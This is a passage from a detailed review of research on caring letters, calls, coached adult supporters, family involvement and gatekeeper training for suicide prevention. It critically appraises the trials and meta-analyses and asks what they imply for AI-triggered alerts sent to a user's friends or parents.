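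Postcards in Persia gives the clearest positive result among the postcard trials. Milner, Spittal and colleagues (2016), in *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*, report a significant fall in attempts and attribute it to the repeated expression of concern and the offer of contact if needed. Suicidal thoughts also became less common. However, both results relied on what participants said a year later, and people who had received friendly cards from a hospital all year may not have wanted to tell it about attempts or suicidal thoughts. Carter and Beautrais used hospital records, which avoid that problem but leave out anyone who did not seek care.

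### The WHO trial

Fleischmann and colleagues reported a drop of about 90% in suicide deaths. Their trial and Motto's were for years the only two randomised trials in suicide prevention to have shown fewer deaths, according to a report hosted by the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC).

However, attempts didn't fall at all. On most accounts of how such a programme works, if it prevents suicides it should also prevent some attempts. People who had regular calls from a health worker may have sought help sooner after an attempt, and so survived more often. They may also have been more willing to report an attempt, which would hide a real fall. Or the difference in deaths may be misleading, because the researchers lost touch with some participants and had fewer occasions for contact with the control group. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions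 and contacts after suicide attempt*, rate the trial as having a high risk of bias.

Even if the result is right, the programme involved much more than sending a message. A health worker sat with each patient for an hour, explained suicidal behaviour and where to find help, and then called or visited nine times. Riblet, Stevens and colleagues have since adapted the programme for American veterans leaving psychiatric hospital and tested it in *A pilot randomized trial of a brief intervention to prevent suicide*, with suicidal thoughts as the main outcome.

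### Texts and telephone calls

Of the six trials, Comtois's is the closest to an alert in its medium, since most people would also receive a friend's first message on a phone. The texts had no detectable effect on either of the main outcomes her team chose in advance, which were current suicidal thoughts and crises serious enough for hospital admission or medical evacuation. The fall in attempts was a secondary outcome, and the team could follow up only about 70% of participants on it. Testing several outcomes also raises the chance that at least one will look favourable by luck. The fall in attempts is therefore a good reason to run another trial, but only weak evidence that the texts reduce attempts.

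AlgoS tailored the contact to the patient. People who had made a first attempt got a card with a number to call, and those who had attempted suicide before got a telephone call in the second or third week. According to *ALGOS*, the published trial plan, the team then sent monthly postcards from the second to the fifth month to patients who couldn't be reached, refused further care, or were found to be in difficulty during the call. Each card came in a sealed envelope and carried the patient's name, the enrolling doctor's signature and the hospital's logo. The difference of about four percentage points would matter a great deal if real, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

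In an earlier French trial, published in 2006, Vaiva's group assigned 605 people who had attempted suicide to a call after one month, a call after three months, or usual care. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* notes that the trial found no significant difference in repeat attempts over 13 months when everyone was counted as assigned. Yet Homan and colleagues list the one-month call as effective. That finding comes from comparing the control group, 22% of whom made another attempt, with only those people whom the callers reached at one month, 12% of whom did. This comparison can make the call look more effective than it is, because people who answer the phone and agree to talk may already be steadier than those who don't. A company would make the same error if it compared users whose friends had responded to an alert with users who had no alert.

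Other trials of calls and cards are mostly discouraging. Milner and colleagues list a trial of phone calls to 632 people in Iran in which attempts were slightly more common among those called, though this could be due to chance. In *Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2013) assigned 373 people to case management plus crisis postcards and 388 to case management alone. Homan and colleagues report no benefit after six months. They also report no benefit for a Swedish trial of two telephone calls, a trial of calls and postcards with about 150 people in each group, or the British "green card" of 1993, which encouraged patients to seek help in a crisis.

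In a small British pilot, Nav Kapur's team combined a leaflet, phone calls and letters, and people who received them returned to hospital for self-harm more often than people who didn't. Milner and colleagues point out that this could reflect a greater willingness to ask for help, not more self-harm. (Homan and colleagues list this trial as effective, which contradicts its result.)

### Letters to American veterans

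By far the largest study of caring letters involved veterans who had contacted the Veterans Crisis Line, run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). From June 2020, the crisis line mailed nine cards over a year to callers whom its staff could match to an address. One card arrived on Veterans Day and the other eight arrived 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 months after the call. Each contained good wishes and came with a separate card listing the crisis line's number and other mental health resources.

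*Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 102,709 veterans. It accurately reports that the letters were not associated with suicide attempts, but that finding does not come from the randomised comparison. Everyone in the trial was due to receive letters, and randomisation decided only whether a counsellor or a fellow veteran signed them. In the year after the call, 7.4% of those with letters from a veteran and 7.6% of those with letters from a counsellor attempted suicide. This is good evidence that the choice of signatory made no difference, at least when the recipient had met neither person, but it cannot show whether the letters worked.

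Reger and colleagues compared 87,926 callers who were due to receive letters with 139,576 cases in which callers got none, mostly because they had called before the programme began. Over the following year, 7.7% of the first group and 7.8% of the second attempted suicide. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09). If the two groups were otherwise alike, the letters could have lowered the rate of attempts by about 5% at most.

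The two groups may not have been alike, because the letters began a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have changed both who called the line and how they fared afterwards. The researchers had planned to compare how outcomes changed over time in the two groups (difference-in-differences). That method works only if outcomes would have followed parallel paths without the letters, and the data did not support that assumption, so they had to settle for statistical adjustment. If the letters brought veterans into closer contact with VA clinics, those veterans also had more chances to tell a clinician about an attempt, so the recorded number of attempts may have risen while the true number fell.

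Reger and colleagues did find that, after adjustment, veterans who got letters were more likely to use outpatient mental health care (hazard ratio 1.19, 1.17 to 1.22), to enter hospital for mental health care (1.14, 1.07 to 1.21) and to visit an emergency department (1.11, 1.07 to 1.14). Before adjustment, use of mental health care was lower in the letters group, where about 71% had an outpatient mental health visit, against 75% of the comparison group. The letters group had also used less of this care in the year before the call (58% against 65%), which the adjustment takes into account. The increase is plausible, and some veterans told interviewers that they had used the enclosed card to find help, but because the study was not randomised, the finding depends on the statistical model.

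*Adapting Caring Contacts for Veterans* describes a smaller VA project covering 348 veterans who had screened positive for suicide risk in an emergency department and received at least six cards. Their emergency visits fell from an average of 2.5 in the six months before to 1.3 in the six months after, and their mental health visits fell too. There was no control group, and visits might have fallen without the cards because people tend to enter such programmes at a bad time. There were too few suicide attempts to analyse.

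A later analysis of 186,514 crisis line callers reached much the same conclusion as the first study. According to The Hospitalist, it found no association between the letters and deaths from all causes or a combined measure of suicide attempts and other self-harm. Outpatient mental health care was again more common among recipients, whether or not the veterans had signs of high psychiatric risk. About 13% had such signs, such as a psychiatric admission or a recent attempt, in the year before their first call. This analysis evaluates the same programme, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the overall results concealed a strong benefit for the most ill.

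The VA also planned to randomise whether some veterans receive further letters. Under the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Are Caring Letters from other Veterans or counselors more effective* (2020), veterans who contact the line again after their year of letters receive either three more or none. Randomising the letters removes the problem of the pandemic. But both groups have already had nine letters, so the comparison tests the effect of extra letters rather than of letters against none, and its stated hypothesis concerns visits to mental health clinics. The registry entry also includes an analysis of suicide deaths, for which national records take about two years to arrive.

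### What the pooled trials show

*Caring contacts for suicide prevention* (Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials and gives more weight to those with more information. It kept closely to Motto's idea and found six randomised trials with 6,218 participants in four countries. One year after the trials began, people who had received messages were less likely to have attempted suicide. Reger and colleagues note that the review no longer found this benefit by two years. For suicide deaths at one year, the results were compatible with either an increase or a decrease. Risk ratios across all outcomes and time points ranged from 0.57 to 1.29.

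The veterans' study came out after Skopp and colleagues published their pooled analysis of six trials, and it covers many times more people than those trials combined. It should be considered, but not simply added to the pool, because its comparison of letters with no letters was not randomised. The randomised trials show, with modest certainty, that messages can work under trial conditions, but the veterans' study suggests that a national programme of cards from strangers may not work.

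Homan and colleagues did a much broader review, looking for trials of any brief intervention or contact for adults who had attempted suicide. They found 36 trials, 23 of which could be used to estimate the effect on repeat attempts. The pooled odds ratio was 0.72 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). If 150 of every 1,000 patients under usual care would make another attempt, an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce that number to about 113.

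Only part of that estimate comes from caring messages. Seventeen of the 36 trials tested brief psychotherapy, typically about five sessions of 80 minutes each. Four combined therapy with later contacts, four were classed as mixed, and eleven tested remote contact such as calls, letters and postcards. The 36 do not include Motto's, Carter's, Beautrais's or Comtois's trials, or Postcards in Persia. They do include the WHO trial, but it could not contribute to the figure for repeat attempts because the WHO paper in the review counted deaths. Two of the eleven remote-contact trials compared telephone calls with face-to-face follow-up, so finding no difference there would mean that calls did as well as appointments, not that they had no effect.

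Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for remote contact, the kind of intervention that most resembles an alert. They give one for brief psychotherapy (odds ratio 0.75, 0.49 to 1.14, from nine trials) and one for the combined programmes (0.96, 0.28 to 3.32, from four), but state that no eligible trials were available for remote contact. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists ten of the eleven remote-contact trials among those that aimed to reduce repeat attempts. The psychotherapy trials and combined programmes also account for only 13 of the 23 trials in the main estimate, and the mixed category could supply at most three more, so at least seven of the pooled trials must have tested remote contact.

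The paper is also inconsistent about the certainty of its main result. The abstract rates the evidence on repeat attempts as moderate certainty, while the main text describes certainty as low to very low across outcomes. Only seven of the 36 trials had a low risk of bias. However, the estimate for repeat attempts stayed between 0.68 and 0.78 when the researchers left out each trial in turn, so it doesn't depend on any single trial.

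### Trim-and-fill

Small trials are less likely to be published if their results are disappointing. If such trials are missing, a pooled estimate will be too favourable. Trim-and-fill estimates the size of this bias.

It starts from a funnel plot, a graph in which each dot is a trial. The horizontal position shows the trial's result and the vertical position shows its precision, with the largest trials at the top. Large trials should cluster near the true effect, while small ones scatter widely on both sides because chance affects them more, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small trials with unfavourable results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel will have few dots.

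The procedure first removes the most extreme trials on the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, and uses those to find a new centre. This is the trimming. It then puts the removed trials back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the thin side, which is the filling. Finally, it pools the real and imaginary trials together. Suppose that the new centre is an odds ratio of 0.84 and that one small trial found 0.40. Since 0.84 is 2.1 times 0.40, its imaginary counterpart would lie 2.1 times above the centre, at about 1.76. (Ratios mirror by multiplication, not by subtraction.)

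Homan and colleagues added four imaginary trials with unfavourable results to their analysis. This raised the odds ratio from 0.72 to 0.84, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.15, so the data no longer ruled out the possibility of no benefit. In the example of 1,000 patients, about 129 would make another attempt instead of 113.

The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because a funnel plot can be lopsided for reasons other than missing trials. Small trials may offer more intensive help, for instance, or treat people who respond better to it, in which case their larger effects are real. Homan and colleagues say the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, and a separate statistical test found no clear sign of asymmetry (p = 0.14). They conclude that publication bias probably doesn't change the overall result. They may be right, but the finding isn't firm,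 since adding four hypothetical trials can make it inconclusive.

### Why the results differ

Chance explains some of the disagreement, since trials of a few hundred people can easily overestimate or underestimate a modest effect. But in the trials Homan and colleagues pooled, more than half of the variation between results for repeat attempts reflected something other than sampling error. They tested whether the type of intervention, the patients or the number of sessions explained that part of the variation, but the results were inconclusive, partly because some categories held so few trials. A 2026 review, *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization*, likewise concludes that nobody yet knows which features make one form of follow-up contact more effective than another.

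The effect of caring letters probably depends largely on how much contact recipients already have. Motto wrote to people who had refused care, and for many of them his letter may have been the only sign that anyone at a clinic remembered them. In the veterans' study, about 70% of recipients saw a mental health professional in the following year anyway. If letters work by providing contact that people otherwise lack, they should help most when recipients hear from nobody else.

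Reger and colleagues suspect that the sender matters. Motto's patients had met the person who wrote to them, and the French postcards were signed by a doctor the patient had seen. The veterans knew neither the counsellor nor the peer, so the finding that the two signatures did equally well doesn't settle whether knowing the sender matters. Many veterans could not remember who had signed the cards, although they could describe in detail how the cards made them feel. If knowing the sender is what counts, a friend should be a better sender than any clinic, but none of these trials tested messages from friends.

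The effect of repetition is harder to judge because nearly every trial that worked used many messages, but so did several that failed. Six postcards in New Zealand made no clear difference, eight in Australia roughly halved the number of repeat episodes, and nine cards to veterans apparently had no effect on suicide attempts. No trial has convincingly shown that a single contact works. The closest is Vaiva's trial of one call after a month, which found a benefit only when the comparison was limited to people who answered.

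The results also depend on the length of follow-up. The effect in Motto's study shrank over the years, and Skopp and colleagues found a benefit for suicide attempts at one year but not at two. Homan and colleagues found that the effect on suicidal thoughts weakened over time, but they found no clear trend in the effect on repeat attempts. A study that stops at six months may find a benefit that would be gone by the second year.

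Researchers also disagree about how the messages work when they do. Milner and colleagues found that trial authors most often credited social support and a better understanding of where to turn for help. The VA's registry entry refers to belongingness, the need at the centre of Joiner's theory. Researchers mostly proposed these explanations after the trials. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes a planned trial of caring texts with 510 veterans and serving personnel. It will measure whether recipients come to feel that they matter to others and are less trapped. If those feelings change before suicidal thoughts do, there will be stronger evidence that the messages work because of their warmth.

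### From a clinic's letter to a friend's call

An AI-triggered alert differs from the messages in these trials at almost every point.

| | Caring contacts in trials | AI-triggered alert |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the organisation's message | The person at risk | A friend, relative or parent |
| Who then makes contact | Nobody else needs to | The notified person, if they choose to |
| Wording that reaches the person at risk | Prepared in advance, with no demands | Improvised, perhaps in alarm |
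| Number of contacts | Usually 6 to 24 | One prompt; any further contact is up to the notified person |
| Timing | A fixed schedule in the months after a crisis | Soon after a worrying chat or search |
| How the sender learned of the danger | The person came to a hospital or called a crisis line | Software inferred it from private activity |
| People covered | Mostly patients treated after self-harm or an attempt | Any enrolled user whose activity raises a flag |

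Some of these differences favour the alert. A letter that arrives a month after discharge can't help on the night someone is in danger. A friend's single call may also lead to weekly visits, which would be closer to Motto's five years of letters than to one postcard.

The other differences make benefit less certain and harm more likely. Motto's letters were the same whether or not the person had suicidal thoughts that week, and recipients were not asked for an explanation. A parent who has just received an alert will probably ask for one. The letters also didn't disclose the patient's condition to anyone else, whereas an alert is designed to. The VA's registry entry lists accidental disclosure as a risk, since the wrong person might open an envelope and learn that a veteran had called the crisis line.

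A company therefore cannot use these trials to estimate how many attempts its notices prevent. But the evidence is better for repeated contact than for a single contact, so a company could remind the notified person to get in touch again after a week and after a month. It could also suggest wording that, like Motto's, expresses concern without demanding an answer. OpenAI and Meta could test this version against the single notice.

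## Do relatives and chosen adults reduce risk when they are recruited and coached?

Very few trials have recruited a suicidal person's own relatives and friends to help. The main exception is the Youth-Nominated Support Team (YST), which the psychologist Cheryl King and her colleagues developed at the University of Michigan. Teenagers leaving a psychiatric hospital name adults they trust, and mental health staff coach those adults for several months. As in Trusted Contact, but unlike with caring letters, the supporters already know the person at risk and have agreed to help.

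### How the Youth-Nominated Support Team works

King's team has tested two versions of the programme. The larger trial tested version II and enrolled 448 patients aged 13 to 17 at two American hospitals between 2002 and 2005. In the previous four weeks, all had either attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts that were frequent or involved a plan. About 74% had attempted suicide at some point, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019). The researchers randomly assigned 223 teenagers to the programme plus usual treatment and 225 to usual treatment alone.

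Teenagers in the programme began by naming an average of 3.4 adults each from their family, school or community. Parents had to approve the choices. About three-quarters of the teenagers named a parent, according to Medical Xpress' *Fewer deaths seen among young adults who got extra adult support* (2019), a University of Michigan press release. Others chose coaches, teachers or youth group leaders.

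A staff member then invited the adults to a teaching session of about an hour, held individually or in a group. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates social programmes, the session covered the teenager's diagnosis and difficulties, the treatment plan and the reasons for it, the warning signs of suicide, how to reach emergency services, and how to talk with the teenager.

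For the next three months, staff telephoned each adult every week to answer questions and discuss problems. They urged the adults to contact the teenager weekly to ask about recent activities, listen to worries and encourage the teenager to keep going to treatment. The staff were psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses with at least three years' experience, and they had to complete 12 hours of training and pass an exam before coaching anyone.

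The teenagers got less contact than planned. Each adult was in touch an average of 9.5 times over the 12 weeks, including 7.6 times in person, according to the National Mentoring Resource Center's *Youth-Nominated Support Team*. For almost a third of the teenagers, fewer than two adults kept up contact for the whole period. According to the press release, 656 adults received calls from staff, or 2.9 per teenager, so some of those named probably never took part. Even so, the average teenager had about 28 contacts over the 12 weeks.

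### No clear effect on attempts

The first version lasted six months and let teenagers name one person their own age as well as adults. King, Kramer and colleagues tested it with 289 hospitalised teenagers in *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* (2006) and found no overall effect on suicidal ideation or attempts. Parents' ratings of day-to-day functioning improved more for girls in the programme than for other girls. Girls' suicidal ideation also fell more, but only in an analysis of those who had actually received the programme. This kind of analysis can make a programme look more effective than it is, as it did in Vaiva's trial of telephone calls.

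In the trial of version II, suicidal ideation fell faster during the first six weeks among teenagers who had attempted suicide more than once, but this benefit had disappeared by 12 months. The other teenagers showed no such benefit. The researchers found no effect on suicide attempts, depression or hopelessness.

The trial was small enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm on suicide attempts. Even if one in five teenagers in the control group had made an attempt during the year, the trial could have reliably detected only a reduction of about half or more. Researchers also lost track of about a fifth of the participants by 12 months.

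King's team wondered whether the programme had been too "lightweight" to change such serious problems. They also suggested that some teenagers may have felt like more of a burden, though they had no data on this. Joiner's theory gives a reason to take this seriously, since a teenager who believes they are a burden now has three adults giving up time for them every week. If trained adults can have that effect, an untrained friend responding to an alert might too.

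### Two deaths against thirteen

*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, published by King, Arango and colleagues in 2019, reported how many participants had died in the 11 to 14 years after leaving hospital. The team searched for all 448 in the National Death Index, a US register. Two people in the programme group had died, compared with 13 in the control group.

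The hazard ratio for death in the control group compared with the programme group was 6.62 (confidence interval 1.49 to 29.35). The inverse, which compares the programme group with the control group, is 0.15 (0.03 to 0.67), so the programme may have cut deaths by anywhere from a third to 97%.

Arnold Ventures lists the causes:

| Cause of death | Programme plus usual treatment (223 people) | Usual treatment alone (225 people) |
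|---|---|---|
| Drug overdose | 0 | 8 |
| Suicide | 1 | 3 |
| Infection related to drug use | 0 | 1 |
| Traffic accident | 0 | 1 |
| Homicide | 1 | 0 |
| All causes | 2 | 13 |

Drug overdoses account for most of the gap. The difference in suicides, three against one, is far too small to show an effect by itself. If the programme had no effect, each of the four suicides would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about five times in eight.

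The true number of suicides may be higher, because officials often cannot tell whether someone who took an overdose intended to die. The press release counts suicides and drug deaths of unknown intent together, giving eight in the control group and one in the programme group, so five of the control group's eight deaths must have been drug deaths of unknown intent. If all five were suicides, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight to one about 4% of the time. That would be some evidence that the programme prevents suicide, but it depends on treating every uncertain death as a suicide.

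The timing of the deaths also matters for alerts, which are meant to help within hours. Everyone who died was at least 18, and participants were between 15 and 16 on average when they entered the trial, so most of the deaths must have come well after the coaching ended. If the programme saved lives, it probably did so by changing how people fared as young adults rather than by getting them through the dangerous first weeks at home.

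### Better treatment or a chance finding

King's team suggested more treatment as one possible explanation, since the adults had encouraged the teenagers to stick with it. In the year after leaving hospital, teenagers in the programme attended an average of 26.2 psychotherapy sessions, compared with 22.5 in the control group, and 9.4 appointments about medication, compared with 8.5. About 12.1% took part in outpatient drug or alcohol treatment, compared with 6.0% of the control group.

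Those differences look too small to explain the gap in deaths. If the percentages apply to everyone in the trial, about 27 people in the programme group had outpatient drug treatment, compared with 13 or 14 in the control group. For treatment to account for the eight fewer overdose deaths, it would have had to prevent a fatal overdose in more than half of those 13 or so extra patients. Mad in America's *Youth-Nominated Social Support Reduces Mortality for Suicidal Adolescents* reports that nobody who engaged in drug treatment had died by the end of the study. But at the trial's overall death rate, only one or two deaths would be expected among the 40 or so people treated, so it is not surprising that there were none.

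The adults may have helped in other ways. King suggested that small benefits could have built on one another over the years. A teenager who learned at 15 to accept help from a teacher may have found it easier to ask for help at 22, and some of the chosen adults presumably stayed in touch. The National Mentoring Resource Center says that teenagers in the programme felt more supported than the others, but in an earlier commentary on the same page it says that the original trial had no data on this. Because the evidence is unclear, the explanation remains a guess.

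The result could also be a fluke, although chance alone would rarely divide 15 deaths as unevenly as 13 to two (Arnold Ventures gives a p-value of 0.004). The trial was not designed to test the effect on deaths. Its primary outcome was suicidal ideation, according to its registry entry in MedPath, *Youth Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*. King's team examined deaths after the programme had shown little effect on anything else, and Arnold Ventures warns that a study with many outcomes can produce a false positive.

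As a rough check on that warning, suppose the researchers had tested ten unrelated outcomes and the programme affected none of them. The probability that at least one would give a p-value of 0.004 or lower is about 4%. Testing many outcomes therefore weakens the finding but doesn't explain it away.

The size of the effect is a stronger reason for doubt. Few treatments of any kind cut deaths by 85%, and this one lasted three months and had no detectable effect on suicide attempts in the first year. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With only 15 deaths, the difference could reach statistical significance only if at least 12 were in one group, so the study would have either missed a modest benefit or greatly overestimated it.

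In other respects, the analysis was sound. Staff who matched participants to death records didn't know who had been in which group, and the researchers analysed everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. The programme group had also reported more drug use at the start, which makes it harder to attribute its lack of overdose deaths to a control group that happened to be at higher risk. A randomised comparison can show cause and effect, even years later, so the press release is a little too modest in saying that this study cannot. The comparison's weaknesses are that it rests on so few deaths and that nobody had planned it in advance.

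Organisations that rate evidence have reached different verdicts. CrimeSolutions raised the programme from "No Effects" to "Promising" in 2020 because of the mortality finding, although its profile lists the programme's goals as reducing suicidal ideation, depression and hopelessness and improving functioning, none of which had improved at 12 months. SPRC wrote in *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from so few deaths. The finding led to an exchange of letters in *JAMA Psychiatry*, which published *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention For Suicidal Adolescents And Mortality Outcomes-Reply* in July 2019. King's team and Arnold Ventures called for a new trial.

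### The search for a replication

Nobody appears to have repeated the result. Mughal, Young and colleagues (2025, *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self‐harm*) searched up to June 2024 for trials of any treatment for adolescents who had harmed themselves. They found 24 trials with 3,470 participants, and the only two that tested YST were King's.

Across all 24 trials, six people died in the treated groups and 15 in the comparison groups, but the pooled estimate, which weighs each trial separately, showed no significant difference (p = 0.42). One trial, YST-II, seems to account for more than the whole difference in deaths. Mughal and colleagues withheld the number of deaths in each trial to protect confidentiality, but if they used the same figures as King's team, the other 23 trials had four deaths in the treated groups and two in the comparison groups.

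However, the other 23 trials are a poor test of King's finding because most followed participants only briefly, and 18 of the 24 recorded no deaths. In YST-II, the difference emerged once participants were adults, so researchers who stopped after a year or two would not have seen it.

Two newer studies adapt the programme for other groups. Tundra Space's *Youth Nominated Support Team*, a copy of a trial registry entry, describes a study at the University of California, Irvine, of 70 people aged 12 to 25 at high risk of psychosis. The study is due to finish in November 2026. Columbia University is running a 40-participant pilot for young people on probation, according to Decentrialz's *Adapting Youth Nominated Support Team (YST) to Prevent Suicide*. These studies may show whether the programme can work in new settings, but they are too small to show whether it prevents deaths. If 5.8% of the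 control group died, as in King's trial, and the programme halved that rate, a new trial would need about 770 people in each group and more than a decade of follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### Hou's review of social support

A broader review seems to offer much stronger support for involving friends and relatives. *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews programmes that try to prevent suicide by giving people support directly. In the ten randomised trials that counted suicides, people who received support were about half as likely to die by suicide as those who did not (risk ratio 0.48, confidence interval 0.27 to 0.85). In the 14 that counted people who attempted suicide, the risk ratio was 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07), which is compatible with anything from a 27% fall to a 7% rise in risk.

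Hou and colleagues conclude that lay people can play an important role if they are properly informed. Their pooled trials say little about that, because most did not test it. The text of the review identifies ten separate trials among those it pooled:

| Who provided the support | Trials named in the review |
|---|---|
| Adults chosen by the person at risk | YST-II |
| Mentors, companions or members of a veterans' community | A mentoring scheme for young people, a companionship scheme for older adults, a programme for veterans |
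| Mainly clinics, health workers or researchers, by letter, card, email, call or visit | Motto's letters, the WHO trial, Postcards in Persia, AlgoS, postcards to young people seeking help, emails to soldiers and veterans |

Only YST-II clearly relied on relatives and other adults whom participants had chosen. It contributed one suicide in the intervention group and three in the control group. The pooled result looks favourable even without it. When Hou and colleagues left out the two trials with the longest follow-up, YST-II and Motto's, the risk ratio fell further, to 0.34 (0.17 to 0.69).

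The WHO trial probably has much more influence on the pooled estimate. Suicides fell significantly only in face-to-face programmes (risk ratio 0.16, 0.05 to 0.53), and the WHO trial, in which health workers met each patient, reported a drop of about 90%. That result is doubtful, so the pooled estimate is probably doubtful too.

Hou and colleagues offer several explanations for why deaths fell and attempts did not. Support may make attempts less likely to be fatal, for example because someone is nearby. People may also misreport attempts, whereas most data on deaths came from official records. Either could be true, but only nine studies reported both outcomes, so the two estimates are partly based on different people.

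The review also contains little evidence that the programmes made people feel less alone. Three studies measured thwarted belongingness, the unmet need to belong in Joiner's theory, and none found a significant difference between the groups after the programme. But one of the three found that loneliness fell, and another study found that people thought more support was available to them.

### Family involvement in safety planning and treatment

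Clinicians often involve relatives in a more structured way through a safety plan, a short written list that a patient and clinician draw up together for use in a crisis. The patient first records the signs that a crisis is building, then things they can do alone until it passes. They then list people and places that provide company or distraction, people they can ask for help, and professionals and crisis lines. The plan also covers how to make the home safer. A relative can help write it, agree to be named on it, and find out beforehand what the patient would want them to do.

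Trusted Contact covers one part of such a plan, the person to ask for help, but no clinician helps the user choose that person or makes sure the two talk beforehand.

Trials rarely test the relative's part in a safety plan separately. An American trial of 66 hospitalised teenagers, for example, combined safety planning with family involvement, practice in managing emotions and a phone app for use after discharge. Mughal and colleagues pooled its results with those of another single-session treatment and found no clear reduction in repeat self-harm.

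Longer treatments that involve the family have better results. Mughal and colleagues found six trials with data specifically on suicide attempts, all of individual therapy with some family involvement. In the treated groups, 17 of 318 teenagers (5.3%) attempted suicide, compared with 35 of 317 (11.0%) in the comparison groups. The pooled difference was 4.6 percentage points (0.7 to 8.6). This is the best evidence so far that a programme involving relatives can reduce attempts, but a therapist also treated the teenagers in all six trials, so we can't tell how much the relatives contributed, if anything.

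Treatment lowered the proportion of teenagers who harmed themselves again by 7.5 percentage points in the 11 trials that involved families and reported repeat self-harm, compared with 5.8 points in the six without family involvement. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, as its confidence interval runs from roughly 16 points in favour of family involvement to 12 points against. The trials also differed in many other ways, including the kind of therapy.

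Better family relationships may not be enough to ease suicidal thoughts. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* reports results for a family programme that Wharff and colleagues tested in 2019. It gives the difference between groups as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. By the last follow-up, family functioning was about half a standard deviation better in the treated group (d = 0.53, 0.17 to 0.88), usually considered a medium-sized effect. Suicidal thoughts were nearly the same in the two groups (d = −0.01, −0.34 to 0.33). A company that asked parents whether an alert had brought the family closer could therefore get encouraging answers even if the teenager's suicidal thoughts had not eased.

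The Swedish trial in *Preventing suicide with Safe Alternatives for Teens and Youths (SAFETY)* was a stricter test because the control group also received therapy. Thirty young people who had recently shown suicidal behaviour, each with at least one parent available, received 12 weeks of either family-based cognitive behavioural treatment or supportive therapy. Three months after treatment, two in the family group (14%) and four in the other (27%) had attempted suicide. The researchers designed the trial mainly to test whether a larger one was feasible, and a difference of two people is very weak evidence about which treatment is better.

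### A coached team and a single alert

The supporters in King's programme received far more help than anyone who gets an AI-triggered alert. They had an hour of teaching tailored to one teenager, then a weekly call from a professional who knew the case. A trusted contact gets a short notice and a link to general advice, with nobody to consult the following week about how the conversation went. Teenagers in the programme also received about 28 contacts from several adults, whereas an alert prompts one person to check in.

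If that much coached contact had no detectable effect on attempts within a year, there is little reason to expect a large effect from a single alert, unless the alert does something the programme did not. An alert can arrive during a crisis, whereas the adults in King's trial followed a weekly routine. It can also tell someone about a danger they didn't know about. Every family in King's trial already knew, because the teenager had just been in hospital, so the trial could not measure the effect of finding out.

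The teenagers in the trial also had plenty of other help. Even the control group attended more than 22 therapy sessions in a year, so support from a few adults may have added little. A chatbot user who has told nobody and sees no therapist has more to gain from a friend's attention, as did Motto's patients who had refused care. But a large part of the adults' job was to encourage treatment, and this user has no treatment for a friend to encourage.

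OpenAI could bring Trusted Contact closer to King's programme without much redesign. The contact has to accept an invitation, usually well before any crisis, and could be offered a short course then. After an alert, a trained person could call the contact weekly for a while. OpenAI could also let users name several contacts, in case one is asleep or away. Some coaching might take place online. *A coach-supported, digital parenting programme for parents of adolescents* (Cao, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of such a course for parents of teenagers at risk of suicide, though a pilot cannot show whether the course prevents attempts.

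King's programme also differs from alerts to parents in that teenagers could choose an aunt or a coach, subject to their parents' approval. About a quarter did not name a parent. Those teenagers may have distrusted their parents or assumed that their parents would help anyway. OpenAI's and Meta's systems for teenagers would alert a parent or guardian in either case.

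## Does training teachers, peers and the public prevent suicide attempts?

Gatekeeper training teaches non-specialists to notice suicide risk, ask about it and refer the person to help. Most trainees are teachers or other professionals, though some courses also reach parents, friends and the general public. Gatekeepers usually train before they know who will need them, unlike the coached adults in King's programme. People who receive an AI-triggered alert are expected to do roughly what gatekeepers do, but without the training. If gatekeepers rarely act, there is reason to doubt that these recipients will.

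### What QPR teaches

The best-known course is Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), which Paul Quinnett introduced in 1995. In about 90 minutes, trainees learn to recognize the warning signs of suicide, ask the person directly about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to someone who can provide it. Quinnett (2023) says in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program* that 6 million people have taken the training.

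The course can prevent an attempt only if trainees remember what they learned, feel able to use it, notice that someone is in danger, ask about it, and then get that person to a professional whose help works. Quinnett, whose institute runs the course, concedes that professional services are often missing, understaffed or poorly trained in suicide risk, and that trainees' skills fade in the months and years after the course.

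An AI-triggered alert does the noticing for its recipient. It leaves the recipient to ask, persuade and refer.

### From knowledge to action

Courses reliably change what people know and how confident they feel, but change what they do much less. *School-based gatekeeper training programmes in enhancing gatekeepers' cognitions and behaviours* (Mo, Ko and Xin, 2018) reviewed 14 studies, including a well-known trial of QPR in American schools. Most of the studies were methodologically weak. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* (Plöderl, Fartacek and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 28 day-long courses with 427 participants. The table gives the results of the American trial and the Austrian evaluation as Cohen's d, for which 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large.

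| Step | QPR in American schools, after one year | Austrian courses, after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about suicide | 0.44 | 0.60 |
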